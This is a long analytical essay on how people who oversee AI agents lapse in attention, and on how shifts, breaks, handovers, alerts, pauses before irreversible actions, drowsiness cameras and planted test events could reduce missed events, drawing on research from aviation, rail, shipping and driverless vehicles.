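Ines's employer would most like to know how many events she misses without anyone finding out. This depends on more than the chance of a miss. Write n for the number of transient events in a watch, c for the chance that she notices her lapse and finds the event by scrolling back, and f for the chance that an audit or a complaint reveals it later if she doesn't. Then

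undetected misses per watch = n × p × e^(−d/m) × (1 − c) × (1 − f).

Nobody has measured these quantities together in people who oversee agents, and the estimate depends heavily on each one. Suppose Ines works five watches a week. With one ten-second event a week, she would miss one through a lapse about every seven years. With 20 such events in every watch, she would miss one about every four weeks. Both estimates include misses that she or someone else later discovers.

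The number of events depends on how many actions an agent takes and how often they go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the hazard per opportunity, which here would be the chance that a given action causes a dangerous event. It also cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Long runs like the one Ines watches may therefore be unusual, and most systems may offer few opportunities for a lapse to matter.

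Incident reports can't show how many events an overseer missed, because events that nobody noticed go unreported. Planted test events would help, because the employer would know how many it had planted. An overseer can miss a test event because of a lapse, a habit of approving everything or a misunderstanding, and the miss alone doesn't show which. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* nevertheless treats a miss as direct evidence that the overseer's judgement has got worse.

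Researchers could separate lapses from other causes of misses by planting obvious events that stay on screen for different lengths of time. If overseers missed 12 percent of the events visible for five seconds and 10 percent of those visible for a minute, brief lapses could explain only about two percentage points of the 12 percent miss rate, and perhaps less, since a shorter event also leaves less time for reading.

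If the true chance of missing a ten-second event is 0.26 percent, an employer would need about 3,800 test events to see ten misses. Adding that many would also change the job, because people are better at finding things that turn up often. It may be more practical to measure the overseers' lapses directly and calculate the misses from those.

The measurements would have to be continuous. Jones and colleagues point out that a reaction test can't show how long a lapse lasts, because it doesn't show when the lapse began. Brain recordings may not be enough either. Ten air traffic controllers had 101 lapses on the PVT, but four experts who examined recordings of the controllers' brain activity and eye movements could identify only six. A camera could time the microsleeps of someone watching a log, but lapses with open eyes would be much harder to measure.

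## Shifts, breaks and rotation of overseers

Ines watches for four hours because the afternoon lasts that long, and her employer has little research to use in deciding whether to relieve her sooner. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) point out in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* that no agreed standard for the longest safe watch is based on vigilance research. They cite a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work in which performance got worse within 5 to 15 minutes.

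Taken literally, that would mean relieving Ines every 15 minutes. But even if her employer knows when a decline starts, they can't tell from that how large it will be. Sharpe and colleagues add that effect sizes often exceed 0.70, and conclude that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. The statistic they use, partial eta squared, usually leaves out stable differences between people, so it can be high even when those differences are much larger than the effect of time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also notes that the decline doesn't always appear and may be easier to see in a group than in one person.

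### What a break restores

Very short breaks sometimes improve performance. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, people did an unstimulating visual task in blocks, and a one-minute break between blocks brought their performance back towards its earlier level. The paper suggests that brief breaks reduce mind wandering by temporarily boosting motivation.

Other researchers use longer breaks. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review, defines a short break as 3 to 10 minutes. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* describes an experiment with a 12-minute break and cites earlier studies in which about ten minutes was enough to improve performance. After the 12-minute break, participants were still not keen to go back to work, with a median motivation rating of 3 and a range of 1 to 7.

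*Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015) gives the clearest example of breaks failing to help. Twenty-five students looked at 1,000 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same person, resting for five minutes after every 200 pairs. They correctly recognised 73 percent of the pairs that showed different people around the first break, but only 60 percent around the fourth. Their accuracy did not differ reliably between just before a break and just after it. A group from an earlier experiment, who had no enforced breaks, did about as well. By the end, the students were resting for one minute for every two minutes of work, so more rest seems unlikely to have prevented the decline.

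The students' errors look more like shallow review than lapses. Each pair stayed on the screen until the student answered, so a brief lapse would have done little harm. The students also sped up, from 3.5 seconds per correct answer around the first break to 2.2 seconds around the fourth, and increasingly answered "same person". Familiarity may also have played a part, because they saw every pair five times. If shallow review does explain the errors, a five-minute break might help Ines notice the upload but do little to make her check a batch more carefully.

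In a second experiment, Alenezi and colleagues moved students to a new room after every 200 pairs, but this didn't stop the decline either. Border Force, which checks passports at the British border, had suggested both ideas, the second because its officers could swap desks. The students did the same task in every room, so the experiment is weak evidence against rotating overseers between different kinds of work, which Mitchell and colleagues have proposed. Sharpe and colleagues call for trials that compare structured rotation with attempts to improve people's attention.

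Even when a break helps, the benefit may not last. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of controllers' working hours, describes two studies by Tucker and colleagues in which attention improved only for the first half hour after a break. An overseer who watches for two hours between breaks would then spend the last hour and a half without the benefit.

Recovery is also hard to measure in the tasks most like Ines's. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* explains that tests with rare targets are less reliable than tests with constant responses because they produce fewer responses in a given time. They could easily miss a small improvement after a break, or fail to show that there was none.

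### Limits in other jobs

Air traffic controllers are the usual example of people whose work schedules take the limits of attention into account. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, write that guidelines now require controllers to take breaks at intervals determined by vigilance research. They don't give the intervals, and the work they cite for the claim dates from 1977.

*Rostering in Air Traffic Control* concludes that controllers need a break after every two hours of continuous work, but finds no agreement on how to time breaks. In laboratory studies, the vigilance decrement is usually complete long before two hours, so the limit looks like a compromise between keeping controllers alert and avoiding frequent handovers. It may suit controllers better than it suits Ines, because they talk to pilots and give instructions, while she mostly reads.

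Airport baggage screening is closer to the laboratory tasks because screeners look at a stream of mostly harmless images. Alenezi and colleagues cite research in which screening accuracy fell markedly after 20 to 30 minutes. This finding supports short turns at an X-ray screen better than the air traffic review supports two-hour turns, although accuracy can fall without lapses becoming more frequent.

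The rules for self-driving vehicles put more emphasis on readiness and qualifications. The November 2023 version of the UK government's *Code of Practice* for trials states that the law requires a driver or operator who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". This person should monitor the road and the vehicle even when the vehicle hasn't signalled for help, and the organisation running the trial should consider using more than one driver or operator. The Code allows the operator to sit outside the vehicle, which would make the job rather like Ines's.

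*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found no US federal standards for remote assistance, in which people in an office advise driverless vehicles that get stuck. California has begun to set its own standards, and the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff.

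Companies therefore have a lot of freedom in setting hours. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its remote assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks. They must leave their workstations during lunch and other breaks. Aurora also limits personal phone use and irrelevant conversation in the workspace.

Ines's employer shouldn't treat this as evidence that people can watch for 12 hours. Aurora's assistants respond to help requests from trucks, and the company says that if nobody responds, the truck will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Brief lapses therefore matter little in this job. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, appears to work similarly. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43,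 which would be far too few to watch every vehicle live. These jobs are a good model for approving an agent's requests, but not for watching its log.

### Waymo's programme for test operators

Waymo's test operators are a better comparison, because they sit in a vehicle that drives itself and have to take over if it makes a mistake. In a safety report, Waymo (2020) describes how it manages their fatigue. Operators take a psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) when they arrive at work. In the vehicle, an automated system triggers an alert if they close their eyes or look away from the road, and small tasks break up the monotony. They take several breaks per shift and fill in a fatigue survey at the end of each one. Waymo may suggest more rest depending on their answers.

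*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) covers how to prevent, monitor and mitigate fatigue. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) reports that operators fill in a fatigue survey on their own devices, and that employers aren't meant to use it to judge performance. If an operator's fatigue rating is high, a supervisor can have them take a break or do physical activity. The monitoring system can also send live video of the operator to someone elsewhere, who judges whether they are alert. Operators who are too tired to drive safely get other work for the day.

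The programme's main strength is that it uses more than one sign of fatigue. An operator who feels fine but keeps closing their eyes will set off the alert, and one who feels exhausted can say so before their eyes begin to close. But Waymo's safety report doesn't give the length or spacing of the breaks, so another employer couldn't copy the schedule. It also doesn't compare lapses with and without the programme. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute reviewed and helped refine the programme, which is some reassurance, but expert review can't show how well it works.

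Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that volunteers watching Waymo's cars in early tests became distracted or showed signs of fatigue, even after being told to pay attention. Waymo concluded that the safest solution was a car that needed no human intervention.

### Naps

A nap could reduce the sleep pressure that builds up over a day or a week of short nights, but the newest study only indirectly supports napping at work. Belhout, Poudevigne and colleagues (2026), in *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, followed 32 adults for seven weeks of ordinary life. Ten slept about seven and a half hours a night throughout the week. The other 22 slept just over six hours on weeknights and longer at weekends, and nine of these habitually took afternoon naps, averaging 53 minutes. In the third and seventh weeks, everyone took a 30-minute PVT at around 9 a.m.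 on Monday and Friday.

On Mondays the three groups did about equally well. On Fridays, both groups with short nights had significantly more lapses in the last ten minutes of the test than in the first ten, and the nappers were no exception. Reaction times slowed significantly only among those who didn't nap. Within the napping group, people who napped more often had a smaller rise in lapses (correlation −0.75). They averaged about two naps per working week. (The text of the paper gives this figure per weekday, which seems to be a slip.)

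Belhout and colleagues interpret the correlation as a dose-response effect, in which more naps bring more protection, but with nine people the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and −0.9. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to nap. People with time for frequent naps may have had easier weeks, and habitual nappers may benefit more from naps than others do. The tests took place in the morning, so they don't show whether a nap at noon would help Ines at two o'clock.

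In the study, the effect of short nights of sleep was hard to see on Monday but clear by Friday, and it appeared mainly towards the end of a half-hour test. An employer who needs one long watch in the week should probably not schedule it for Friday.

The case for napping is stronger at night, because overseers have more sleep pressure. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* recommends night breaks long enough for a short sleep. But overseers may be groggy when they wake, so they would need time to wake fully before taking over the log.

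### Deciding when someone needs relief

A reaction-time test at the start of the shift may not show which overseers will become too tired to work. Waymo's safety report describes fast and accurate reactions on arrival as a sign that an operator is well rested and less likely to become fatigued during the day. Such reactions are a reasonable sign of rest across a group of people, but Innes and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on using them to predict an individual's later fatigue, because results on the PVT, a reaction-time test, barely predicted who would have microsleeps shortly afterwards.

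van Klaren, Maij and colleagues (2024), in *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*, point out that a PVT captures only one moment and that nobody can take it while doing another job. They tested a possible replacement, a strip of ten electrodes worn around each ear. Employees of a Dutch aerospace centre had their brain activity recorded in the morning and late afternoon, on a normal day and on a day when they had got up three hours early. After the short night and a day's work, some electrodes picked up stronger alpha waves. But the strength of the waves didn't correlate with how sleepy people felt or how fast they reacted, so an employer couldn't yet use it to decide when someone should stop watching.

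A test on arrival could still keep someone from monitoring the log after a sleepless night, because PVT lapses rise steeply with time awake. A conversation might work as well. May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company that answered Markey's questions, asks its remote assistants before every shift whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. Neither a test nor a conversation can predict how an overseer will feel three hours later.

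Overseers could instead ask for relief when they feel sleepy. They should always be able to, but it may be that few would. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied eight people who supervised small self-driving buses in Linköping, Sweden. Over two months, 27 percent of shifts followed less than six hours' sleep, but the operators rated their sleepiness 7 or higher on the Karolinska scale in only 1 percent of shifts. They gave the ratings before and after work, so some may have been sleepy in between. They may also have coped well, or got used to short nights, as the volunteers in Van Dongen's experiment seemed to.

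In an earlier study of almost the same group, Ahlström and colleagues recorded where operators looked. The operators failed to look right in 38 percent of the situations where they should have, and failed to look behind the bus in 58 percent. They were generally alert enough during these drives, so the missed glances probably had more to do with habit or trust in the vehicle than with sleepiness. Relieving operators only when they felt sleepy would have prevented few of these missed glances.

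Fixed shifts are therefore a better default than relief on request, but overseers should have both. An overseer who doesn't notice that she is getting worse will still stop at the end of her shift, and one who feels terrible after ten minutes won't have to wait. Overseers also need to be able to ask for relief without being punished. Aurora gives remote assistants time off for fatigue and has a policy against retaliating when they report it. Without similar protections, Ines may prefer to keep working while tired.

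### Handovers, staffing and nights

Every change of overseer risks losing information. Suppose Ines knows that two odd-looking web addresses are harmless and that a yellow warning still needs attention. If Tomas takes over without knowing this, he may stop the agent needlessly or assume that she has already dealt with the warning. Shorter turns increase these risks because they require more handovers. Changing overseers every 20 minutes takes 72 handovers a day, compared with 48 for half-hour turns and 12 for two-hour turns. However, a newcomer could also notice something that Ines has stopped questioning, such as a column of implausible arrival dates.

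Unlike an aeroplane, an AI agent can usually be paused. If the agent stops while Ines briefs Tomas, neither of them can miss a new action. A two-minute pause at each of 48 handovers would stop the agent for 96 minutes a day. The pause also has to cover everything the agent has already started, such as a queued email that might still go out. An employer with only one overseer could pause the agent for ten minutes in every hour, which would be cheaper than hiring a second overseer but would stretch 24 hours of the agent's work to just under 29.

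Continuous cover is expensive to staff. A week has 168 hours, so covering one seat takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, even if nobody takes a break, a holiday or a sick day. If each person watches for only half of their shift, the number doubles to 8.4. People can use much of their time off watch for other work, such as checking finished records.

Nights are the hardest hours to staff well, because lapses rise sharply when people have been awake since morning. An employer with offices far apart can avoid the problem by passing the work between time zones. Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Midnight in Arizona is three in the afternoon in the Philippines, so day-shift workers there could cover American nights, though this may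 not be why Waymo chose those locations.

Markey's office objects that distance adds delay. Waymo reports that a signal takes 250 milliseconds to reach its overseas staff and 150 to reach its US staff. An extra tenth of a second might matter for a car in traffic, but hardly would for an overseer reading a line that stays up for eight seconds. The office's concern about foreign data protection laws is more relevant to Ines's employer, because an overseer abroad would see guests' passport numbers. The overseas team would also need to know enough about hotel bookings to recognise a mistake.

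### A roster for a 24-hour run

Suppose the hotel chain wants its agent to run for 24 hours and has a second office eight hours ahead of the first. Six people could cover the run in pairs:

| Time at the first office | Who watches | Their local time |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00–15:00 | Two overseers at the first office | 07:00–15:00 |
| 15:00–23:00 | Two more overseers at the first office | 15:00–23:00 |
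| 23:00–07:00 | Two overseers at the second office | 07:00–15:00 |

This schedule eliminates Tomas's night shift. Within each pair, one person watches the log for 30 minutes while the other spends 10 minutes away from the screen and 20 minutes auditing completed batches. One of these half hours becomes a meal break. The agent pauses for two minutes whenever they swap, and the outgoing overseer writes down any open warnings and anything odd that turned out to be harmless. Each person watches for about four hours in total, as Ines does now, but never for more than 30 minutes at a time.

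Half-hour turns are a compromise between avoiding microsleeps and limiting handovers. Many of the men in the steering study had not yet had a microsleep at 20 minutes, but turns that short would add 24 handovers a day. Conditions in that study favoured sleep, and an overseer who has just walked around the office might go longer without a microsleep.

The second person in each pair isn't watching the log, so this roster doesn't provide the protection of two independent overseers. An employer who wanted that would have to add a third person per shift or give up the auditing. For persistent events such as the swapped dates, auditing is probably the better use of the second person's time. The auditor could start with batches that the agent completed late in someone's turn. Sharpe and Tyndall describe a similar practice in some hospitals, where software flags cases for a second look if staff completed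 them at times when attention tends to be poor.

If a run lasts several days, no overseer should finish a shift at 23:00 and start another at 07:00. After travelling home and back, they might get only five or six hours' sleep. In Innes and colleagues' experiment, a night of three and a half hours' sleep more than doubled the number of microsleeps.

None of these choices has direct evidence from people who oversee agents. Some have support from other jobs or from laboratory tasks, and the rest are guesses:

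| Choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody works at night | Borrowed | Reaction tests during long periods awake |
| No early shift straight after a late one | Borrowed | Joystick task after a short night |
| 30-minute turns | Borrowed, weakly | Laboratory vigilance tasks and baggage screening |
| Ten minutes away from the screen | Borrowed, weakly | Break experiments, with conflicting results |
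| Relief on request as well as by the clock | Borrowed | Studies of sleepy drivers and Waymo's practice |
| Auditing between turns | Guess | It may not rest the attention that watching needs |
| Pausing the agent at each handover | Guess | It removes new events but may disrupt the agent's work |

If the hotel chain has no second office, it could change what the agent does at night. It could schedule uploads, emails and anything else that takes effect immediately for the daytime, and have the agent copy records into the new system overnight. A rested overseer could correct any mistakes in the copied records the next morning.

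## Alerts and checks that work when the overseer has lapsed

Even a rested overseer on a half-hour turn will sometimes lapse. Her employer can limit the damage by alerting her, by calling someone else if she doesn't respond, and by making the agent wait before it does anything it can't undo.

### From the trigger to the second person

An alert has a trigger, which is the condition that sets it off, and a signal, such as a light or a sound. Someone then has to acknowledge the signal, usually by pressing a button. If nobody does, a good alert escalates by calling a second person, and if that person doesn't answer either, the machine does something safe.

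Ships' watch alarms offer a detailed model, because an officer who keeps watch while an autopilot steers has a job rather like Ines's. The International Maritime Organization's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) describe an alarm that stays silent for a set period of three to 12 minutes. If the officer hasn't pressed a reset button by then, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer still doesn't respond, an alarm sounds there 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, one sounds wherever the captain or a back-up officer is, loudly enough to wake them. If nobody responds within a further 90 seconds, an alarm sounds for other crew members.

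An officer who falls asleep just after pressing the button could therefore sleep for up to twelve and a half minutes before anyone else hears an alarm. That may be soon enough on the open sea, but Ines's agent can upload 900 passport numbers in 20 seconds. If she had to press a button every 20 seconds, she would press it 720 times in a four-hour watch. A timed alarm can catch an overseer who has fallen asleep or left the room, but not one who has lapsed for a few seconds.

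The agent's own action is a better trigger for an alert about the upload. Suppose the software that runs the agent recognises any attempt to send a file outside the company. It holds the upload, makes a sound and shows Ines a message. If she hasn't answered after 15 seconds, the sound gets louder. After 30 seconds it calls Tomas, and after two minutes it calls their manager. If nobody answers, the file stays where it is. The agent can keep copying records, because people can correct those later, but it stops completely after ten minutes. These intervals are close to the ones for ships, but they matter less here because the upload is already on hold.

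### A message that scrolls away, a message that stays, and a pause

The table shows what would happen if Ines lapsed for ten seconds just as the web address appeared.

| Design | When she looks back | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The message scrolls away | The address left the screen two seconds ago, and the upload is half finished | She may not find out until her audit |
| The message stays until she acknowledges it | The address is still there, and the upload is half finished | Some of the passport numbers have already gone |
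| The agent pauses before the upload | Nothing has left the company | She may approve the upload without thinking |

A message that stays on screen keeps Ines from missing the event altogether. Only the pause prevents the harm, because it makes the agent wait however long her lapse lasts. If nobody answers, the pause has to end in a refusal. If the software approved the upload automatically after 30 seconds, a long enough lapse would have the same effect as her approval.

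Pauses don't prevent shallow review, and too many of them could lead to approval fatigue, so Ines's employer should keep them for irreversible actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that the agent could also offer several options at such a point instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Ines might choose between uploading the file, converting it with the company's own software and leaving it for a colleague. She could still pick the top option out of habit, but she would at least see that there was a safer one.

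The main weakness of pauses is that someone has to list the dangerous actions in advance. Ines's employer can require a pause before uploads, deletions, payments and emails, but not before a harmful action that nobody thought of. Ines has to watch the log for those, so it still matters whether she is paying attention.

### Why a click doesn't show understanding

Railways have known for decades that people can acknowledge an alert without taking it in. Many locomotives have an alerter, which warns an engineer who hasn't touched the controls for a while and applies the brakes if the engineer still doesn't respond. In August 1990, two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, at about 3:15 a.m., killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) concludes that one of the engineers failed to stop at a signal because he was asleep, distracted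 or inattentive.

The engineer's alerter should have gone off before the crash, about a minute after he last moved the throttle. The Board suspected that he had reset it without fully waking up. A light on the alerter flickered for about ten seconds before the sound began, and in a dark cab it was bright enough to see through closed eyelids. The engineer knew the light well and could reset the timer just by touching something like the wiper switch. The Board couldn't prove this, but it recommended research into alerters that require some thought to reset.

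Stopping train engineers from resetting alerters while dozing proved hard. In 1999, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that regulators had funded a prototype to prevent this. But Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015) describes alerters that still accepted inputs that don't necessarily show the crew is engaged.

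Ines's employer could require her to answer a question about each message before she approves the action. For an upload, she might have to pick the destination from three web addresses. Someone who clicked without reading would be right a third of the time, and with two such questions would get both right a ninth of the time. A right answer suggests that she read the address, but not that she considered whether the site was safe.

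Harder acknowledgements also have drawbacks. The Board noted that older alerters were intrusive or interfered with engineers' work, and that engineers often tampered with them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) allows a gentler alternative for cars. A drowsiness warning may intensify until the driver acknowledges it, and the car can count better driving as an acknowledgement. Better driving is stronger evidence of alertness than a button press, but this check only works when the person's job produces a steady stream of behaviour to measure, which Ines's job does not.

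### Whether the signal gets through

A sudden signal can attract attention without keeping it. In one vigilance experiment, a sudden cue just before each item slowed the loss of sensitivity, but only when the items came at a constant pace. When the timing varied, the cues raised overall sensitivity but didn't stop it from declining. A constant pace also helped on its own.

An agent's log lines appear at irregular intervals, so making each new line flash probably wouldn't stop Ines's performance from declining. The software could instead hold new lines briefly and release them at a steady pace. She would then see each action slightly late, which would be acceptable if the agent already paused before irreversible actions. The experiment gave a cue before every item, so it doesn't show how well a rare alarm would rouse someone who has lapsed.

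People can hear an alert with their eyes closed, but a soft chime may not get through to a sleep-deprived overseer. According to the review *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, people whose eyelids are drooping also do worse on vigilance tasks in which they listen for signals. Brain scans of sleep-deprived people link slow eyelid closure to changes in the networks involved in attention, so a closed eye is partly a sign that the brain is responding less. The review's evidence on sound comes from attention tests, though, and a loud alarm might work much better. The standards for ships use a first alarm meant to alert the officer without startling them, followed later by one that can wake a sleeper.

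People may also stop responding to a signal they hear too often (habituation). Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, looked for this in a locomotive simulator and didn't find it. They ran only a short series of pilot studies with a few engineers, and they recommend further observations on working trains. The result is a reason not to assume that habituation is inevitable, but the studies were too small to show that frequent alerts are safe.

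### Detecting a lapse from response times

If software could tell when Ines had lapsed, it could alert her even when the agent was doing something nobody had thought to list. Researchers have tried to detect lapses from people's response speed in tasks that require constant responses. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews several such methods.

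In one experiment, people pressed the space bar after each word of a text. The computer interrupted them when their last ten presses averaged less than 55 percent of their usual time. This rule predicted mind wandering, and fast readers also did worse on a comprehension test. In another experiment, the warning sign was a response that was unusually slow compared with the person's last five. Later attempts to confirm that people speed up before their minds wander have had mixed results. In data from 386 people, speeding up predicted errors but didn't consistently predict reports of mind wandering.

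None of these rules would work on Ines's log, because she responds only about twelve times in four hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes a slower version for approvals, which tracks whether an overseer spends less and less time on each request while approving just as many. Over several weeks, this could reveal that reviews are becoming shallower. It couldn't detect a particular lapse, and shorter reviews could also mean she had become better at the job.

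### Detecting a lapse with a camera

Carmakers have the most experience of using cameras to detect inattention. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars for buyers and gives points to cars that monitor their drivers. The criteria below come from version 1.2 of its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (July 2026), which Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving* page lists as current.

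| State | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away from the road totalling 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Drowsiness | Above 7 on the Karolinska scale, or an equivalent measure |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

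Carmakers can use other detection methods for some of these states. The car has to warn the driver immediately, and a warning about sleep has to seem more urgent than one about distraction. If the driver is unresponsive, the car has to start taking over within five seconds of a distinct warning, and then slow down or stop safely. Under the protocol, the warning earns only a quarter of the points for microsleeps. The rest are for changing how the car behaves, for example by making its collision warning or automatic braking react at least 0.2 seconds earlier.

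An agent could change its behaviour in the same way. If a camera detected that Ines's eyes had been closed for three seconds, the agent could pause, or ask for approval of actions it would normally take by itself. The software could also highlight the lines that had appeared while her eyes were closed, so that she would know what to reread.

A three-second detection delay would be short enough for Ines's web address, which stays on screen for eight seconds. If she is asleep the whole time, the camera will notice within about three seconds of the address appearing, which leaves about five seconds to wake her or pause the agent. Detection may take slightly longer if she stops taking in the log before her eyes close. The camera would miss many shorter microsleeps, but those would rarely make her miss the address.

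Lapses with open eyes are a bigger problem. Snipes and colleagues found that after a short night and about 20 hours awake, people missed 33 percent of the faint circles in a test. Their eyes were open for two-thirds of those misses, which a detector of closed eyes would have overlooked. Some of these misses weren't lapses, because the circles were hard to see. In the psychomotor vigilance task, where the signal was obvious, people responded late or not at all on 10 percent of trials, and their eyes were open in about 40 percent of those cases.

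A camera can also track a person's gaze. It would show that Ines was looking at her phone, but not that she was thinking about her sister while looking at the log. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, gaze and heart signals only weakly predicted who would catch a defect.

### How accurate the detectors are

Published error rates are discouraging, although they are several years old. *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* (Fredriksson, Lenné and colleagues, 2021) reports that systems for detecting driver distraction caught more than 80 percent of cases, but their false-positive rate could exceed 20 percent. It puts the European legal standard for drowsiness detection at about 40 percent of cases, which several systems could meet with false-positive rates of 11 to 24 percent. A system that relies only on eye closure can misclassify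 yawning or squinting as a microsleep.

European law sets a low standard for drowsiness detection in cars because it expects systems to rely mainly on steering and lane position. The Commission's regulation describes the technology as relatively immature and allows carmakers to test it on as few as ten people. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle rules discussed a similar regulation in March 2026.

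Euro NCAP's tests don't provide better error rates. In its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), an alert test driver wearing something that might obscure their face closes their eyes for up to four seconds, and the laboratory checks whether the microsleep warning is given on time. This tests whether the camera recognises closed eyes, not real drowsiness. The test driver also notes irrelevant warnings while driving on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if a system has serious problems with driver acceptance.

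Results from one job may not apply to another. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) sponsored tests of driver-monitoring systems in a full-sized locomotive simulator between 2022 and 2024. According to its report, the systems need further refinement before railways use them. An office probably has steadier light than a locomotive cab, but a camera system built for drivers could still misclassify an overseer who looks down to take notes.

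### Why most alerts could be false

A detector can be wrong most of the time it goes off even if it is usually right about an alert person, because people are alert most of the time. Write b for the share of time that the person is drowsy, s for the chance that the detector goes off when they are, and r for the chance that it goes off when they aren't. Then

share of alerts that are correct = sb / (sb + r(1 − b)).

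Suppose the software judges Ines once a minute, and she is drowsy for 12 of the 240 minutes in her watch (b = 0.05). Fredriksson and colleagues don't say what time span their percentages cover, so this example assumes they apply to each minute. A drowsiness detector with s = 0.4 would go off in about five of the 12 drowsy minutes and, with r between 0.11 and 0.24, in 25 to 55 of the 228 minutes when she is alert. Only 8 to 16 percent of the alarms would be correct, and Ines would get a false alarm every four to nine minutes.

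A more sensitive detector wouldn't solve this. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.2, as in the distraction systems, only 17 percent of alerts would be correct. For half of them to be correct at that sensitivity, the detector could go off in only about 4 percent of the minutes when the overseer was attentive.

The same detector would be more useful after a bad night. If Ines were drowsy for half of her watch, 62 to 78 percent of the drowsiness alerts would be correct. An employer who can't tolerate many false alarms might use a detector only on night shifts, or when an overseer says they slept badly.

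People learn to ignore alarms that are often false. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten people roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. When 25 percent of the alarms were genuine, for example, they responded to about 25 percent. If Ines did the same, she would respond to at most 16 percent of her drowsiness alerts and, on average, to fewer than one of the five correct alerts per watch. However, her alerts would be less reliable than any in the experiment, and she might take them more seriously because she knows what could happen if she missed an upload.

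How much a false alarm disrupts the work also depends on what the alert does. If each one paused the agent for 30 seconds, 25 to 55 false alarms would delay it by 12 to 28 minutes in an afternoon. Only highlighting the lines from the past minute would be much less disruptive. An inaccurate detector could therefore still be useful for triggering quiet aids like highlighting, with the loud alarm reserved for when the overseer's eyes stay closed for several seconds.

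### Planted test events

An employer can plant problems to check whether overseers notice them. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the weapon was a test. Ines's employer could add a log line about an upload that never happened, or a wrong date to a copy of a batch. The log line would test whether she was attentive at that moment, while the wrong date would mostly test how thoroughly she reviews.

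Testing an overseer takes a surprisingly large number of planted events. If she misses a share q of n test events, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n).

For a miss rate of 3 percent, 100 test events give a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, which is larger than the rate. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 1,100 events. At 230 watches a year, that would take almost five years with one test per watch, or about one year with five.

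It takes fewer tests to show that the miss rate is low. If Ines caught 99 test events in a row, her employer could be 95 percent confident that she missed fewer than 3 percent. But an overseer who missed 2 percent would have about one chance in seven of catching all 99. Combining the results of ten overseers would give an answer ten times as fast, but the average could hide one person who lapses far more than the rest.

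Frequent tests also make suspicious events more common. Suppose Ines sees 10,000 log lines per watch, and one dangerous line in a week of five watches. Five tests per watch would raise the share of lines that look dangerous from one in 50,000 to about one in 1,900. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so she would probably catch more real events too. Her miss rate on the tests would then be weak evidence of how well she would do if the tests stopped.

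Evidence from airport security suggests that this side effect is useful. In 2013, Jeremy Wolfe's group had 125 newly trained US airport screeners search simulated bags for threats. The screeners did better when half the bags contained a threat than when at most one in 20 did. They also did better with rare threats after a block with frequent threats and full feedback than they had before it. The study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, and the screeners searched pictures of bags, which don't change while a screener looks away. A short practice session before each watch might help Ines in the same way, without putting fake events in the real log.

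The tests could also lead her to assume that any dangerous-looking line is fake, because with five tests per watch, 25 of the 26 she sees each week would be. She therefore has to treat every one as real until the software identifies it as a test, and the tests have to look like real events.

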